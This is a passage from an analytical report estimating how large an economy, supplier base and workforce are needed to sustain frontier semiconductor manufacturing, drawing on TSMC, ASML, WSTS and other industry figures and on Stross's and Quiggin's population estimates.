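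All three cases include the cost of developing new nodes. If customers only wanted to keep existing plants operating, they would have to cover the running costs, about $9 billion a year. Replacing plants as they wear out is harder to price, but would cost about $22 billion a year if plants last 15 years and suppliers can keep their teams together on a third of today's research budget. The one-third is a guess, since no company has tried to preserve the skills to build EUV machines while developing nothing new.

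### How much of TSMC's spending pays for growth?

TSMC's capital spending would give a much higher figure for upkeep. TSMC (2026) reported spending $40.9 billion in 2025. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, the company planned to spend $60 to 64 billion in 2026 and kept that plan unchanged in October.

Most of this money pays for new capacity. TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October. Tom's Hardware reports that the company built or converted nine fab sections a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, and planned to increase its capacity for 2-nanometre and A16 chips by 70 percent a year through 2028.

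Depreciation roughly measures the cost of upkeep. In the first half of 2026, TSMC bought NT$847 billion of plant and equipment and recorded NT$360 billion in depreciation. At that rate, full-year depreciation would be about $23 billion, so counting the whole capital budget as upkeep would overstate the cost nearly threefold.

Depreciation is also a flawed measure. It was no higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, even though TSMC had forecast in January that it would rise by a high-teens percentage for the full year, according to MarketBeat (2026). A company starts to depreciate a machine only when it is ready for use, so the figures did not yet include much of the new equipment, while older equipment was dropping out of them. Depreciation also reflects what TSMC originally paid for its machines, and new ones cost more. But many machines work for much longer than five years.

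The correction lowers what a foundry needs but leaves its suppliers worse off. If TSMC only replaced worn-out equipment, its equipment orders would fall by more than half. A steady market therefore supports fewer machine makers than a growing market of the same size.

### How much of the chip boom is price?

World chip sales in 2026 give a distorted picture of the break-even market. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body that compiles sales data, forecast in December that sales for the year would reach $1.803 trillion. That is 126.6 percent more than in 2025 and $292 billion more than WSTS had expected in the spring, according to 凤凰网's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026).

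Memory accounts for most of the increase. WSTS expected memory sales to rise 344.8 percent to $1.023 trillion and logic chip sales to rise 55.1 percent to $464.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The memory forecast implies sales of about $230 billion in 2025, so memory accounts for nearly $800 billion of a total increase of about $1 trillion.

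Very little of that growth came from shipping more memory. The *McClean Report*, a market forecast from the research firm TechInsights, projected that makers would ship only 8 percent more bits in 2026, at an average price 268 percent higher, according to 鉅亨網's *記憶體均價恐暴漲268%！AI狂潮推升半導體市場直衝1.7兆美元* (2026). At 2025 prices, those shipments would have brought in about $249 billion, and world chip sales would have risen 29 percent, to $1.03 trillion, instead of 127 percent. Higher memory prices therefore account for about three quarters of the forecast growth.

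The research firm Gartner (2026) made a similar forecast, with memory revenue rising from $220 billion to $837 billion and all other chip revenue from $589 billion to $718 billion. After the same adjustment to memory prices, growth is 18 percent. Gartner made its forecast in August, before the strong third quarter that led WSTS to raise its own.

Neither adjustment separates price from volume perfectly. Part of the rise in the average price reflects a shift towards high-bandwidth memory rather than higher prices for the same product. The *McClean Report* estimates that high-bandwidth memory costs about four times as much to make as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Processor prices also rose, and the adjustment leaves those increases in.

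The price rise is still evidence of how much buyers will pay. They paid roughly $775 billion extra for memory in a single year, about 15 times the central estimate for the whole minimum chain, and bought slightly more of it than before. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that memory took 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and forecasts 68 percent for 2027. The foundry customers that Goldberg and colleagues studied could switch to another technology when one became more expensive. Memory buyers had no alternative, and customers of a last remaining frontier fab would have none either.

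Customers might not stay as willing to pay. The *McClean Report* warns that too much new capacity could arrive in 2028 and 2029 if demand for AI slows. Gartner expected AI data centres to provide 36.5 percent of all chip revenue in 2026, so a large part of the spending depends on a single use that has grown very quickly.

### From a market to an economy

The minimum size of the economy is the break-even market divided by the share of income that people spend on it. TSMC expected its 2026 sales to grow by 44 percent in US dollars (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), which would bring them to about $176 billion. If world output is about $125 trillion, the world spends 0.14 percent of its income on TSMC's products. It spends about 1.4 percent on chips of all kinds, or 0.8 percent if memory is valued at 2025 prices.

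| Share of income spent on the chain | Lean ($30 billion) | Central ($50 billion) | Generous ($145 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (TSMC's sales in 2026) | $21 trillion | $36 trillion | $104 trillion |
| 0.8% (all chips, memory at 2025 prices) | $4 trillion | $6 trillion | $18 trillion |
| 1.4% (all chips in 2026) | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $10 trillion |

In the central case, with today's spending on TSMC, the minimum economy is somewhat larger than the US economy and a little under a third of the world economy. If people put 0.8 percent of their income into the chain, an economy slightly larger than Germany's could pay for it. These figures cover only whether customers could pay, and an economy of that size might still lack the engineers or the suppliers.

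The spending share affects the answer more than anything else. The required economy is about five times larger in the generous case than in the lean one, but ten times larger at the lowest share than at the highest. The top row probably overstates the minimum, because TSMC's sales leave out the memory and design software that the chain's cost includes. The bottom two rows probably understate it, because they count an economy's whole chip budget as spending on the frontier chain, and the economy would also have to buy cheap chips for its cars and washing machines.

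The share could also fall. For decades each new node made transistors cheaper, which gave almost every customer a reason to move to it. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at 5 nanometres and around $11 on TSMC's A16 process, though the second figure is the middle of a wide range. Customers now have to value the extra speed or lower power use enough to pay more per transistor. AI companies do, and Bajarin thinks that without them the frontier would have met a much harder limit. If so, funding for new nodes depends more on what those companies will spend than on everyone else's income.

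### Why companies left the frontier

About two dozen companies made logic chips at the 130 nanometre node in the early 2000s. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain at the newest nodes. A common explanation is that fabs became too expensive for the market to support more of them. A new fab cost around $2.5 billion at the start of the century and now costs about eleven times as much. Over the same period the market for chips other than memory grew roughly fivefold, to $611 billion in 2025 by TSMC's estimate.

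If the number of companies had followed the ratio of market size to the cost of a fab, about a dozen would be left. Part of the difference may come from the cost of developing a process, which has also risen steeply. Competition probably explains much of the rest, as the leader outspent its rivals on research until they could no longer keep up.

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund, stopped developing its 7 nanometre process in August 2018, after it had installed EUV machines in its fab in New York State. Its sales were roughly $6 billion a year, while TSMC had sales of $34 billion and spent about $2.9 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, on research. Matching that research budget would have taken nearly half of GlobalFoundries' sales, before it bought any machines for volume production. GlobalFoundries kept its older nodes, and its largest customer at the frontier,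 the processor designer AMD, moved its 7 nanometre orders to TSMC. GlobalFoundries later made profits of more than $1 billion in both 2022 and 2023.

GlobalFoundries' exit shows that $6 billion of sales was too little to compete with TSMC in 2018, but it might have been enough to develop a 7 nanometre process in a world without TSMC, where GlobalFoundries would have had more customers and could have charged them more. The exit also did not reduce what the world could make for long, because the orders moved to a company with room to grow. Each departure removed one set of fixed costs and left the remaining companies with more sales to cover theirs. The number of companies could therefore have fallen from 24 to three even if customers were spending far more than the minimum needed to sustain one.

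Intel is a more direct comparison with the model. Its manufacturing division had revenue of $17.8 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, almost exactly the model fab's revenue at full output. The division lost about $10 billion. The model fab only breaks even when it runs full and funds a research budget as large as TSMC's, so a heavy loss is plausible for a company with several half-empty fabs. But nearly all of the division's revenue came from Intel's own product divisions at internal prices, and some of the loss reflects manufacturing problems unrelated to scale.

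TSMC's 2018 results give the most useful upper limit on the sales a frontier foundry needs. That year, on sales of $34 billion, or 0.04 percent of world output, TSMC brought the 7 nanometre process into volume production, prepared the next one and still kept more than a third of its revenue as operating profit. The minimum for a foundry at that time must have been well below $34 billion, as long as other chipmakers were also buying from its suppliers. Newer nodes cost more, but TSMC's sales have grown faster than the cost of new capacity. By Bajarin's estimates, adding capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5 nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2020, and $28 billion or more for 2 nanometre in 2025. That cost rose by at least 75 percent, while TSMC's yearly sales rose by about 170 percent.

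## How many suppliers are needed, and what does their concentration show?

Customers get no chips if one essential company is missing, even if they spend enough to cover the costs of the whole supply chain. Nobody has published a full list of the companies involved, but TSMC and ASML both count their own suppliers.

### Counting the suppliers

TSMC had 1,451 "tier 1" suppliers in 2025, meaning companies that sell to it directly and receive more than three orders a year, worth over NT$5 million (about $160,000). The threshold is low enough to include firms that have little to do with making chips, and the count excludes the suppliers' own suppliers. Most of the money goes to far fewer companies, with 135 suppliers of materials and equipment covering the top 75 percent of TSMC's purchasing categories and spending.

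About 900 companies sell ASML the parts and modules that go into its products. The usual figure of 5,100 suppliers, from ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, also includes about 4,200 that sell everything else a large company buys. Winston's newsletter article on EUV machines treats all 5,100 as supporting ASML's output. ASML gets about 80 percent of its parts and materials from outside, and the 900 companies have suppliers of their own, which ASML does not count.

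ASML has grown much faster than its number of parts suppliers. In 2019 it had about 790 of them and sales of €11.8 billion, according to its *A 20-year dream becomes reality*. By 2025 its sales had nearly tripled, to €32.7 billion, and it sold 43 percent more lithography machines, but it had only about 14 percent more parts suppliers. A machine needs roughly the same parts whether its maker builds ten a year or fifty. If ASML shrank back to its 2019 size, it would probably still need around 800 parts suppliers, each with fewer orders.

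Some parts have only one source. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, makes all the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, and ASML warns that losing this supplier would effectively put ASML out of business. Even a slightly worse mirror would be a poor substitute. As Winston explains, light in an EUV machine reflects about eleven times, and each mirror returns at most 70 percent of it, so at most about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. If each mirror returned 65 percent, less than 1 percent would reach the wafer, which is less than half as much light.

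Most other links in the supply chain have a handful of suppliers. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and five make about 90 percent of silicon wafers. TSMC produces most of its own masks, but the coated glass blanks for EUV masks come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. A few firms, most of them Japanese, sell advanced photoresist. Linde, Air Liquide and a few other multinationals supply most industrial gases, but some gases come from very few places, which became a problem for helium in 2026. In advanced packaging, TSMC is far ahead of Amkor and SPIL.

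If one memory maker has as many direct suppliers as TSMC, and the four other large machine makers each have as many parts suppliers as ASML, the total is about 7,400, including the suppliers of TSMC and ASML themselves. Many companies would appear on several lists, and if half the entries are duplicates, about 3,700 remain. A full chain therefore needs roughly 4,000 to 7,000 companies in its first two tiers, and more behind them. The number that nobody could replace within a year or two is certainly much smaller.

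### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so a single supplier with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply-chain chokepoints with data up to July 2026, gives the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory about 57 percent. If the other two have 22 and 21 percent, the index is

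57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which matches Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result, here about 2.4. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

The table gives Akimitsu's figures for the links that matter most to chips. For wafers and for chipmaking equipment as a whole, the study gives only the combined share of the five largest companies, so the table shows the lowest index consistent with that share.

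| Link | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Tungsten | China, 79% | 6,242 | 1.6 |
| High-bandwidth memory | one firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Silicon wafers | top five, 90% | at least 1,620 | at most 6.2 |
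| Chipmaking equipment | top five, 70% | at least 980 | at most 10.2 |

Measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own packaging method, so TSMC's 90 percent share partly reflects a narrow definition. The equipment figure uses too broad a definition, because it combines machines that cannot replace one another, including ASML's.

The effect can be large for fabs. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 percent, which gives a concentration index above 8,400. That share comes from a 2021 study. OECD data, which include everything below 20 nanometres, imply a share of about 45 percent for Taiwan and an index of about 2,800. For chips of every kind, the OECD found that five economies had 87 percent of world capacity in September 2025, but the ten largest companies had only about half.

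### Does one supplier mean room for only one?

A monopoly does not prove that the market is too small for a second company, since a company can also end up alone because of patents, a merger, government rules or better products. A fall in demand would therefore not necessarily put the only supplier at risk. Akimitsu cites several economists who warn against inferring market power from concentration alone, and the same caution applies to inferring a minimum size.

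Nearly all these explanations apply in part to EUV lithography. ASML started in 1984 as a small company facing strong Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. According to Silicon Canals, it bought specialised parts because it could not afford to make them all. In the late 1990s an American consortium led by Intel paid for EUV research at US government laboratories, and companies needed official approval to use the results. ASML got approval and, according to the encyclopedia article *ASML Holding*, promised in return to set up a research centre in the United States and to buy 55 percent of the components for machines sold there from American suppliers. The US government refused licences to Nikon and Canon, the market leaders at the time. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that also had a licence but had run short of cash.

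Nikon and Canon worked on EUV in Japan, and Nikon built research machines, but neither company brought a production machine to market. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the technology entered high-volume production only in 2019. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of ASML and agreed to pay about €1.4 billion towards its research. A rival would have had to finance the same work without money from its three most important customers. Nikon and Canon kept selling older kinds of lithography machine, and ASML still names them as its main competitors for those machines.

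The licences and the 2001 merger removed competitors before anyone knew how large the market would be. Scale probably mattered too, since chipmakers chose to fund one development programme rather than two, and ASML delivered only 26 EUV machines in 2019 and 48 in 2025. But ASML's current finances suggest that the market is more than large enough to support it. In 2025 it spent €4.7 billion on research and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, so at present prices customers pay enough to fund a second research programme of the same size.

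A market can have only one supplier even when customers spend enough to support two. A newcomer would spend many years and billions of euros before its first sale, and competition would then lower prices.

ASML's 2019 accounts show sales of €11.8 billion. That year it delivered EUV machines, continued developing the next generation, spent €2.0 billion on research and returned more than €1.7 billion to investors. The smallest market that can sustain an EUV maker must therefore be below €11.8 billion a year, at least while the maker also sells older machines.

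Photoresist is different because several companies make similar products. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are all Japanese, so the concentration is much greater by country than by company. If five Japanese firms each held 18 percent of a market, the index would be 1,620 by company, which is below the American threshold, and 8,100 by country. A trade dispute could cut off all five suppliers at once, even though four would remain if one went bankrupt.

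In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened controls on exports of EUV photoresist to that country. Samsung looked for alternatives, and in late 2021 an EUV resist from the Korean company Dongjin Semichem passed Samsung's tests. So the market had room for another maker, but buyers had little reason to pay for one while good Japanese products were available. There may even be more companies than the industry can comfortably support. A Japanese state-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024, partly to encourage mergers among materials makers.

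Gallium has almost the same index as EUV machines but would be far easier to replace. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, as Akimitsu reports. Refiners recover it as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and the study cites an estimate that existing ore and zinc streams could yield five times current production. Other countries could add the equipment to plants that already run. (Gallium also matters less to frontier processors than its place in the table suggests, because those chips are made of silicon. Its main uses are in radio chips, lighting and power electronics.)

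### Who keeps the suppliers in business?

Much of the income that covers suppliers' fixed costs comes from customers who never buy a frontier chip. All but about 48 of the 327 lithography machines ASML sold in 2025 were older types. Chinese customers provided 29.1 percent of its sales, and export rules bar them from buying EUV machines. If those sales earned ASML's average gross margin of 52.8 percent, they produced about €5 billion in gross profit, slightly more than its research budget.

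Suppliers of wafers, gases and chemicals have an even broader customer base. The OECD figures imply that the world's 48 advanced logic fabs can start about 3.5 million wafers a month, in 8-inch equivalents. Fabs in Japan alone can start more than five million, and Japan is not among the top five economies for advanced logic. Frontier fabs buy more than their share of capacity suggests, because an advanced wafer goes through more steps and uses more chemicals. Even so, a maker of ordinary process chemicals probably sells most of its output to older fabs.

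Some published figures overstate older processes' share of the chip market. *Nanomodular Electronics* (Filler and Reinhardt, 2023), a proposal for a simpler way to build circuits, puts the share of processes older than 60 nanometres at 90 percent. That may be true of the number of chips, but it can hardly be true of revenue, since TSMC earned 74 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometres and below.

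Other suppliers barely depend on chips. The insulating film in most processor substrates comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning. Trumpf, which makes the lasers inside EUV light sources, mainly sells machines for cutting and shaping metal. Their other business protects these companies if chip orders collapse, but they can also get into trouble for reasons unrelated to chips, or decide that a small, demanding product is not worth the effort.

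Customers could usually afford to keep such a product going. As Akimitsu explains, a rise in an input's price raises the final product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, which is tiny for most chip materials. Suppose a supplier needs $100 million a year to keep a production line open, and frontier fabs buy $20 million of its output. If all its other customers left, the fabs would have to pay five times as much. The extra $80 million is less than 0.1 percent of TSMC's annual wafer revenue. The sums are much larger for machines, because a small price increase could not replace ASML's sales to older fabs.

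### The third fab

The US government office that handed out $39 billion in chip subsidies expected suppliers to follow the big chipmakers to the United States. But Taiwanese suppliers told Dan Kim, the office's former chief economist, to "come back when there is a third fab", according to ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. With fewer fabs to supply, it made more sense for them to export from Taiwan.

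Invented numbers can illustrate such an answer. Suppose that a local plant has fixed costs of $12 million a year and saves $5 million a year in freight and duties for each fab it supplies. Two fabs would save $10 million, which is too little, but three would save $15 million and justify the plant. Three fabs is the threshold for opening an additional plant. The supplier can survive with fewer fabs in the United States because its plant in Taiwan is already busy. If the world had only one or two frontier fabs, the supplier would have no such busy plant elsewhere, and would need higher prices or other customers.

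Kim was recalling private conversations, and scale was not the only obstacle. Materials projects did not qualify for the 25 percent tax credit that fabs received, so to compensate, the office would have had to pay about 40 percent of a project's cost instead of the usual 5 to 15 percent.

TSMC began building its third Arizona fab in 2025, so the claim can now be tested. Early evidence suggests a gradual move. That year TSMC bought 65.5 percent of its "indirect" raw materials, roughly those the process uses up, from local sources in Taiwan. Its overseas fabs bought 35.6 percent locally, and the company aims for 42.5 percent in 2026 and 52.5 percent by 2030. The overseas figures also cover fabs in China and Japan, so they are only a loose guide to Arizona.

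Suppliers have good reasons to stay close to a group of fabs. Gas companies pipe nitrogen from plants beside the site, and some chemicals spoil quickly or are dangerous to ship. When a machine stops, the chipmaker wants an engineer and a spare part within hours. One warehouse and one team of engineers can serve several neighbouring fabs, so each additional fab costs less to support. Kim argued that clustering also benefits chipmakers. Because a leading-edge fab costs so much to build, a large cluster lowers the average cost of production, and splitting it up makes commercial sense only if customers will pay for the extra security.

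### How long does a replacement take?

A fab cannot simply switch to a new supplier's product, even one with the same chemical formula. As Filler and Reinhardt explain, all the process steps have to be compatible, and each fab has its own machine settings, which its engineers found largely by trial and error. A slightly different photoresist may therefore require changes to the exposure, etching and cleaning steps that follow.

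Before trials begin, TSMC inspects a new supplier's plant, assesses the stability of its quality and supply, and requires agreements on contracts and information security. A wafer takes about three months to pass through the fab, so three rounds of full trials take about nine months. A standard 1,000-hour reliability test adds six weeks. On these assumptions, qualifying a critical material takes about ten and a half months even if nothing goes wrong.

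Real cases have taken longer. Dongjin needed about two and a half years from the start of the export controls to pass Samsung's tests, even with strong support from its customer and government. Samsung itself, a memory maker with decades of experience, got its 12-layer HBM3E memory through NVIDIA's tests in 2025, about a year and a half after announcing it. Ordinary memory is easier to replace because it follows industry standards. Kim, who once worked at SK hynix, told ChinaTalk that the company's chief executive did not want too large a share of a customer's orders, so that the customer would keep other suppliers. Processor buyers do not have that choice, because a design made for one foundry's process cannot be manufactured on another's.

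Companies can do some of this work in advance. Between 2018 and 2025 TSMC completed 166 programmes to develop additional sources of supply, and it plans to reach 185 by 2030. Many inputs evidently had too few sources because nobody had yet paid to qualify another. ASML describes its policy as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying a part from one company while making sure a second could produce it. For many EUV parts, it considers having several suppliers economically impractical.

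Replacing a machine maker would take much longer. ASML needed nine years to get from its first EUV prototype to volume production, and almost ten to develop the next type of EUV machine, even though it already had engineers, suppliers and customers. Keeping existing machines running also takes work. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all are still in use. To support them until at least 2035, its engineers have had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer the company's own parts, because suppliers had ended support and experienced staff were retiring.

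## How many people does it take?

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025. According to TSMC's annual report, 44,690 of them were professionals, a category that includes its engineers, and 24,917 were technicians. More than half the workforce had a master's degree or a doctorate.

That is a small workforce for a company with sales of $122 billion. The model fab that sells 600,000 wafers a year for $18 billion would need about 3,600 people at TSMC's ratio of staff to wafers, or 13,000 at its ratio of staff to revenue. The true number is probably in between, because an advanced wafer takes more work than TSMC's average wafer but sells at a higher profit.

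A complete chain needs several other kinds of company. The table includes one maker each of logic and memory chips. Head counts are rounded from company accounts for financial years ending in 2024 or 2025.

| Part of the chain | Companies counted | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | TSMC | 91,000 |
| Memory | one maker the size of Micron | 50,000 |
| Machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, KLA | 135,000 |
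| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | 33,000 |
| Processor design | one company the size of NVIDIA | 36,000 |
| Total | | about 350,000 |

Adding Samsung's chip division, with nearly 80,000 people in South Korea, and Intel, with about 109,000 before it cut jobs heavily in 2025, would bring the total to more than half a million. Many of these people work on things other than frontier chips, since the machine makers also serve older fabs and much of NVIDIA's staff writes software.

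The whole chip industry is several times larger. The SEMI Foundation, the training charity of the industry association SEMI, expects it to need 2.6 million workers by 2030. Such totals depend heavily on which workers are included. The foundation's world map shows 104,000 in South Korea, while the country's industry association counted about 177,000 in 2021.

### The suppliers' workers

Company head counts leave out the people who make valves for the machine makers or purify chemicals for the fabs. Economists estimate their number with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Suppose a fab spends $100 million on machines, and every company along the chain spends 40 cents of each sales dollar on inputs. The machine maker then buys $40 million of parts, the parts makers buy $16 million of materials, and so on. Total sales, in millions of dollars, are

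100 + 40 + 16 + 6.4 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167.

If every $1 million of sales supports four jobs, the order supports about 667 jobs, of which 400 are at the machine maker.

TSMC's *Sustainability Impact Valuation Report* applies this method to the company's 2025 purchases and estimates 650,000 jobs, or about seven for each TSMC employee. The leading industries are machinery, construction and chemicals.

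This method makes it easy to count things twice. In the example, the $167 million includes the parts once when their maker sells them and again in the price of the machine. This is one reason TSMC's estimate of its suppliers' output, NT$4.57 trillion, is larger than its own revenue of NT$3.81 trillion. Another is that TSMC was buying machines and buildings that it will use for years. The jobs estimate avoids double counting because each job appears only once. But anyone who added ASML's 44,000 employees to the 650,000 would count the people who build TSMC's machines twice.

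Some multipliers also include induced jobs, which exist because chip workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. Oxford Economics counted these jobs in a study for the American chip industry. It estimated that a $50 billion subsidy programme would add 280,000 permanent jobs, including 42,000 in the chip industry, according to I-Connect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States*. That is 6.7 jobs in total for each chip job. An estimate of the minimum population should exclude induced jobs, because chip workers would need shops and restaurants whatever their jobs.

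The result also depends on which jobs are counted. TSMC's *A Responsible Purchaser* gives 358,000 jobs for Taiwan alone, little more than half the worldwide figure. The Taipei Times (2019) reported a similar TSMC estimate of 364,000 for 2018, when the company had only 43,000 employees.

TSMC's figure of 650,000 is probably too high for a steady industry. The method calculates jobs from spending, so it greatly exaggerates swings in employment. By TSMC's estimates, the suppliers' wages supported by its purchases fell 26 percent from 2022 to 2023, then nearly doubled by 2025. Suppliers can hardly have dismissed and rehired people on that scale. Much of the 2025 spending also paid for new capacity.

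Most of these jobs probably don't need rare skills either. Their estimated wages average about $19,000 a year. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, TSMC spent NT$396 billion on pay and benefits for its own staff, or about $140,000 per employee.

Three rough totals cover the plausible range:

- **About 200,000 workers.** This allows 35,000 for one logic fab, one memory fab and their research teams. It adds half of today's staff at the machine, software and design companies, and 75,000 people at makers of parts and materials.
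- **About 500,000 workers.** This takes the 350,000 from the table and adds 150,000 for parts and materials. The addition assumes about 3,700 companies in the first two tiers of suppliers, with 40 people each working on chip products.
- **About 1.2 million workers.** This counts TSMC and all 650,000 of its suppliers' jobs, a memory maker with the same ratio of suppliers' jobs to employees, and the software and design companies.

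### From workers to population

The minimum population follows from two more numbers:

population = workers needed / (share of the labour force available × share of people in the labour force).

About half the population is in the labour force in both Taiwan and the United States. If the chain needs 500,000 workers and can employ 1 percent of the labour force, the labour force must be 50 million and the population 100 million.

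The share of a labour force that the chain could employ is much harder to estimate. The American chip industry estimates that it directly employs about 345,000 people, or 0.2 percent of the country's labour force. In Taiwan, TSMC and its local suppliers employ more than 3 percent of a labour force of about 12 million. Taiwan can specialise this much because it imports most of its fuel and much of its food. A bloc that had to supply itself with everything would find it much harder to reach 3 percent.

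| Workers needed | 3% of the labour force | 1% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 13 million people | 40 million | 130 million |
| 500,000 | 33 million | 100 million | 330 million |
| 1.2 million | 80 million | 240 million | 800 million |

The extremes of the table are the least plausible. An economy of 13 million people would need both a very lean industry and Taiwan's degree of specialisation. The 800 million estimate counts builders and lorry drivers but applies a share that makes sense only for scarce specialists. A range of 40 million to 330 million is more reasonable, with 100 million as a middle value.

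The weakest step in the estimate is the share of the labour force that could work in chipmaking, since no country has tested how high it could go. Wartime economies moved far larger shares of their workers into making weapons, but they could train most of those workers in weeks or months. For chips, the limit is more likely to be the supply of engineers.

The number of engineering graduates provides a rough check on the middle value. If careers last 25 years, 500,000 workers need 20,000 replacements a year. If half of those must be engineering graduates, the chip industry needs 10,000 a year. A population of 100 million with a life expectancy of 80 has about 1.25 million people in each year of age. If 5 percent of them study engineering, 62,500 graduate each year, and the chip industry would need 16 percent of them. In the United States, only about 3 percent of engineering graduates enter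 the industry (Quinn, *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*). At that rate, the same chain would need a population of more than 500 million.

A small economy would have to persuade a far larger share of its engineers to work on chips than a large economy would. Higher pay could attract them, but it would draw them away from other industries, including some that supply the fabs.

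### The guesses of Stross and Quiggin

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it takes between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the current level of technology. He was thinking about space colonies, which would have to make everything for themselves.

The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, which together made nearly everything a modern economy used. The lower figure is based on the need for specialists. Stross guessed that civil aviation alone might need half a million of them, and mines, refineries and universities would need more. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes his example of a niche with only 500 experts. Maintaining it requires training 20 people a year, plus future teachers and enough extra students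 to offset dropouts.

A very small niche, with 50 experts and an average of two new trainees a year, would also get no trainees in about one year out of seven by chance alone (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). It is hard to justify a university course for two students. An employer can train them instead, but only while it still has experts with time to teach.

Stross did not think a complex society could get by with fewer people by simplifying. He argued, in a passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints, that cars and airliners have become safer and more economical by becoming much harder to build and repair. The crew of an early 19th-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, but an airliner's crew cannot maintain their plane that way. Chipmakers, however, could simplify by falling back on older nodes.

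Stross did not calculate his lower bound of 100 million people, and a society of that size has room for very few large specialities. Half a million aviation workers would be 1 percent of its labour force, and frontier chips would take another 1 percent on the middle estimate above. A few dozen industries of this size would leave too few people to grow food, build houses and care for the sick.

The economist Tyler Cowen, replying on Marginal Revolution, guessed that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15 percent poorer, because even very poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports. He thought a smaller world with today's proportions of rich and poor would need many more people to maintain the same standard of living.

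In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), argued that a billion people must be enough. He pointed out that the members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, made nearly everything they needed in the later 20th century apart from some raw materials. By his count, their population did not reach one billion until 1980.

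He then made a lower estimate from American trade. He assumed a US population of 400 million and trade of about 20 percent of output. He added 100 million people abroad to supply the goods that Americans import and another 100 million to meet those people's own needs, for a total of 600 million. The US population is closer to 340 million, which would reduce the total to about 510 million by the same method.

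The trade calculation measures dependence by value, which is a poor guide when some imports have no substitute. EUV machines are a tiny part of American trade, but no number of extra American workers could quickly replace them. The historical argument is stronger because it is based on real economies. But in 1980 their most advanced chips had features about 3 micrometres wide, more than two hundred times the width of the finest lines an EUV machine prints. Making those chips required far fewer specialities, so, as in Becker and Murphy's model, a population that was large enough then may be too small now.

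The number of people needed also depends on their ages. One commenter on Quiggin's post calculated that with 1.5 children per woman and a life expectancy of 85 to 90, only about 45 percent of people would eventually be between 20 and 65. If four fifths of that group worked and nobody else did, the labour force would be 36 percent of the population instead of half, and every figure in the table above would rise by about 40 percent. Quiggin replied that working life now runs from about 25 to 70, which removes much of the problem.

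Both men were also asking about a whole technological society. Such a society could have hospitals, aircraft and computers with mature-node chips, so it might survive even if it were too small to support frontier fabrication. The guesses are rough, and another of Quiggin's commenters thought one million people or fewer could manage with enough automation.

### What a head count misses

Two groups of equal size and education can differ greatly in what they can make, because much of the skill in chipmaking is tacit knowledge. When Stross's readers debated how much this matters, most thought that technical documents could not preserve a skill without living experts to explain the subtleties, according to a comment on Crooked Timber's *The Tasmania Effect* (2010). Another commenter there believed that people with a good enough store of information could re-establish any skill they needed.

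Chipmakers write down a great deal of knowledge. TSMC registered 154,596 trade secrets in 2025 and aims for more than a million in total by 2030. But in planning its training, it assumes that employees learn 70 percent of what they need from experience, 20 percent from feedback and guidance, and only 10 percent from courses.

Intel's practice shows why documents are not enough. When Intel moves a process to another fab, its engineers follow a policy called "Copy Exactly" and reproduce the original in great detail, down to the lengths of pipes. They copy even details that probably do not matter, because they cannot be sure which ones do.

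The same machines can therefore give very different results. Samsung and TSMC both buy EUV machines from ASML, yet press reports have repeatedly put Samsung's yields at 3 nanometres well below TSMC's. Neither company publishes its yields, and the two use different transistor designs at that node, so know-how may explain only part of the gap. Differences in yield still have a large effect on cost. If one fab gets 80 good chips from every 100 and another gets 50, the second needs 60 percent more wafers, and roughly 60 percent more workers, for the same output.

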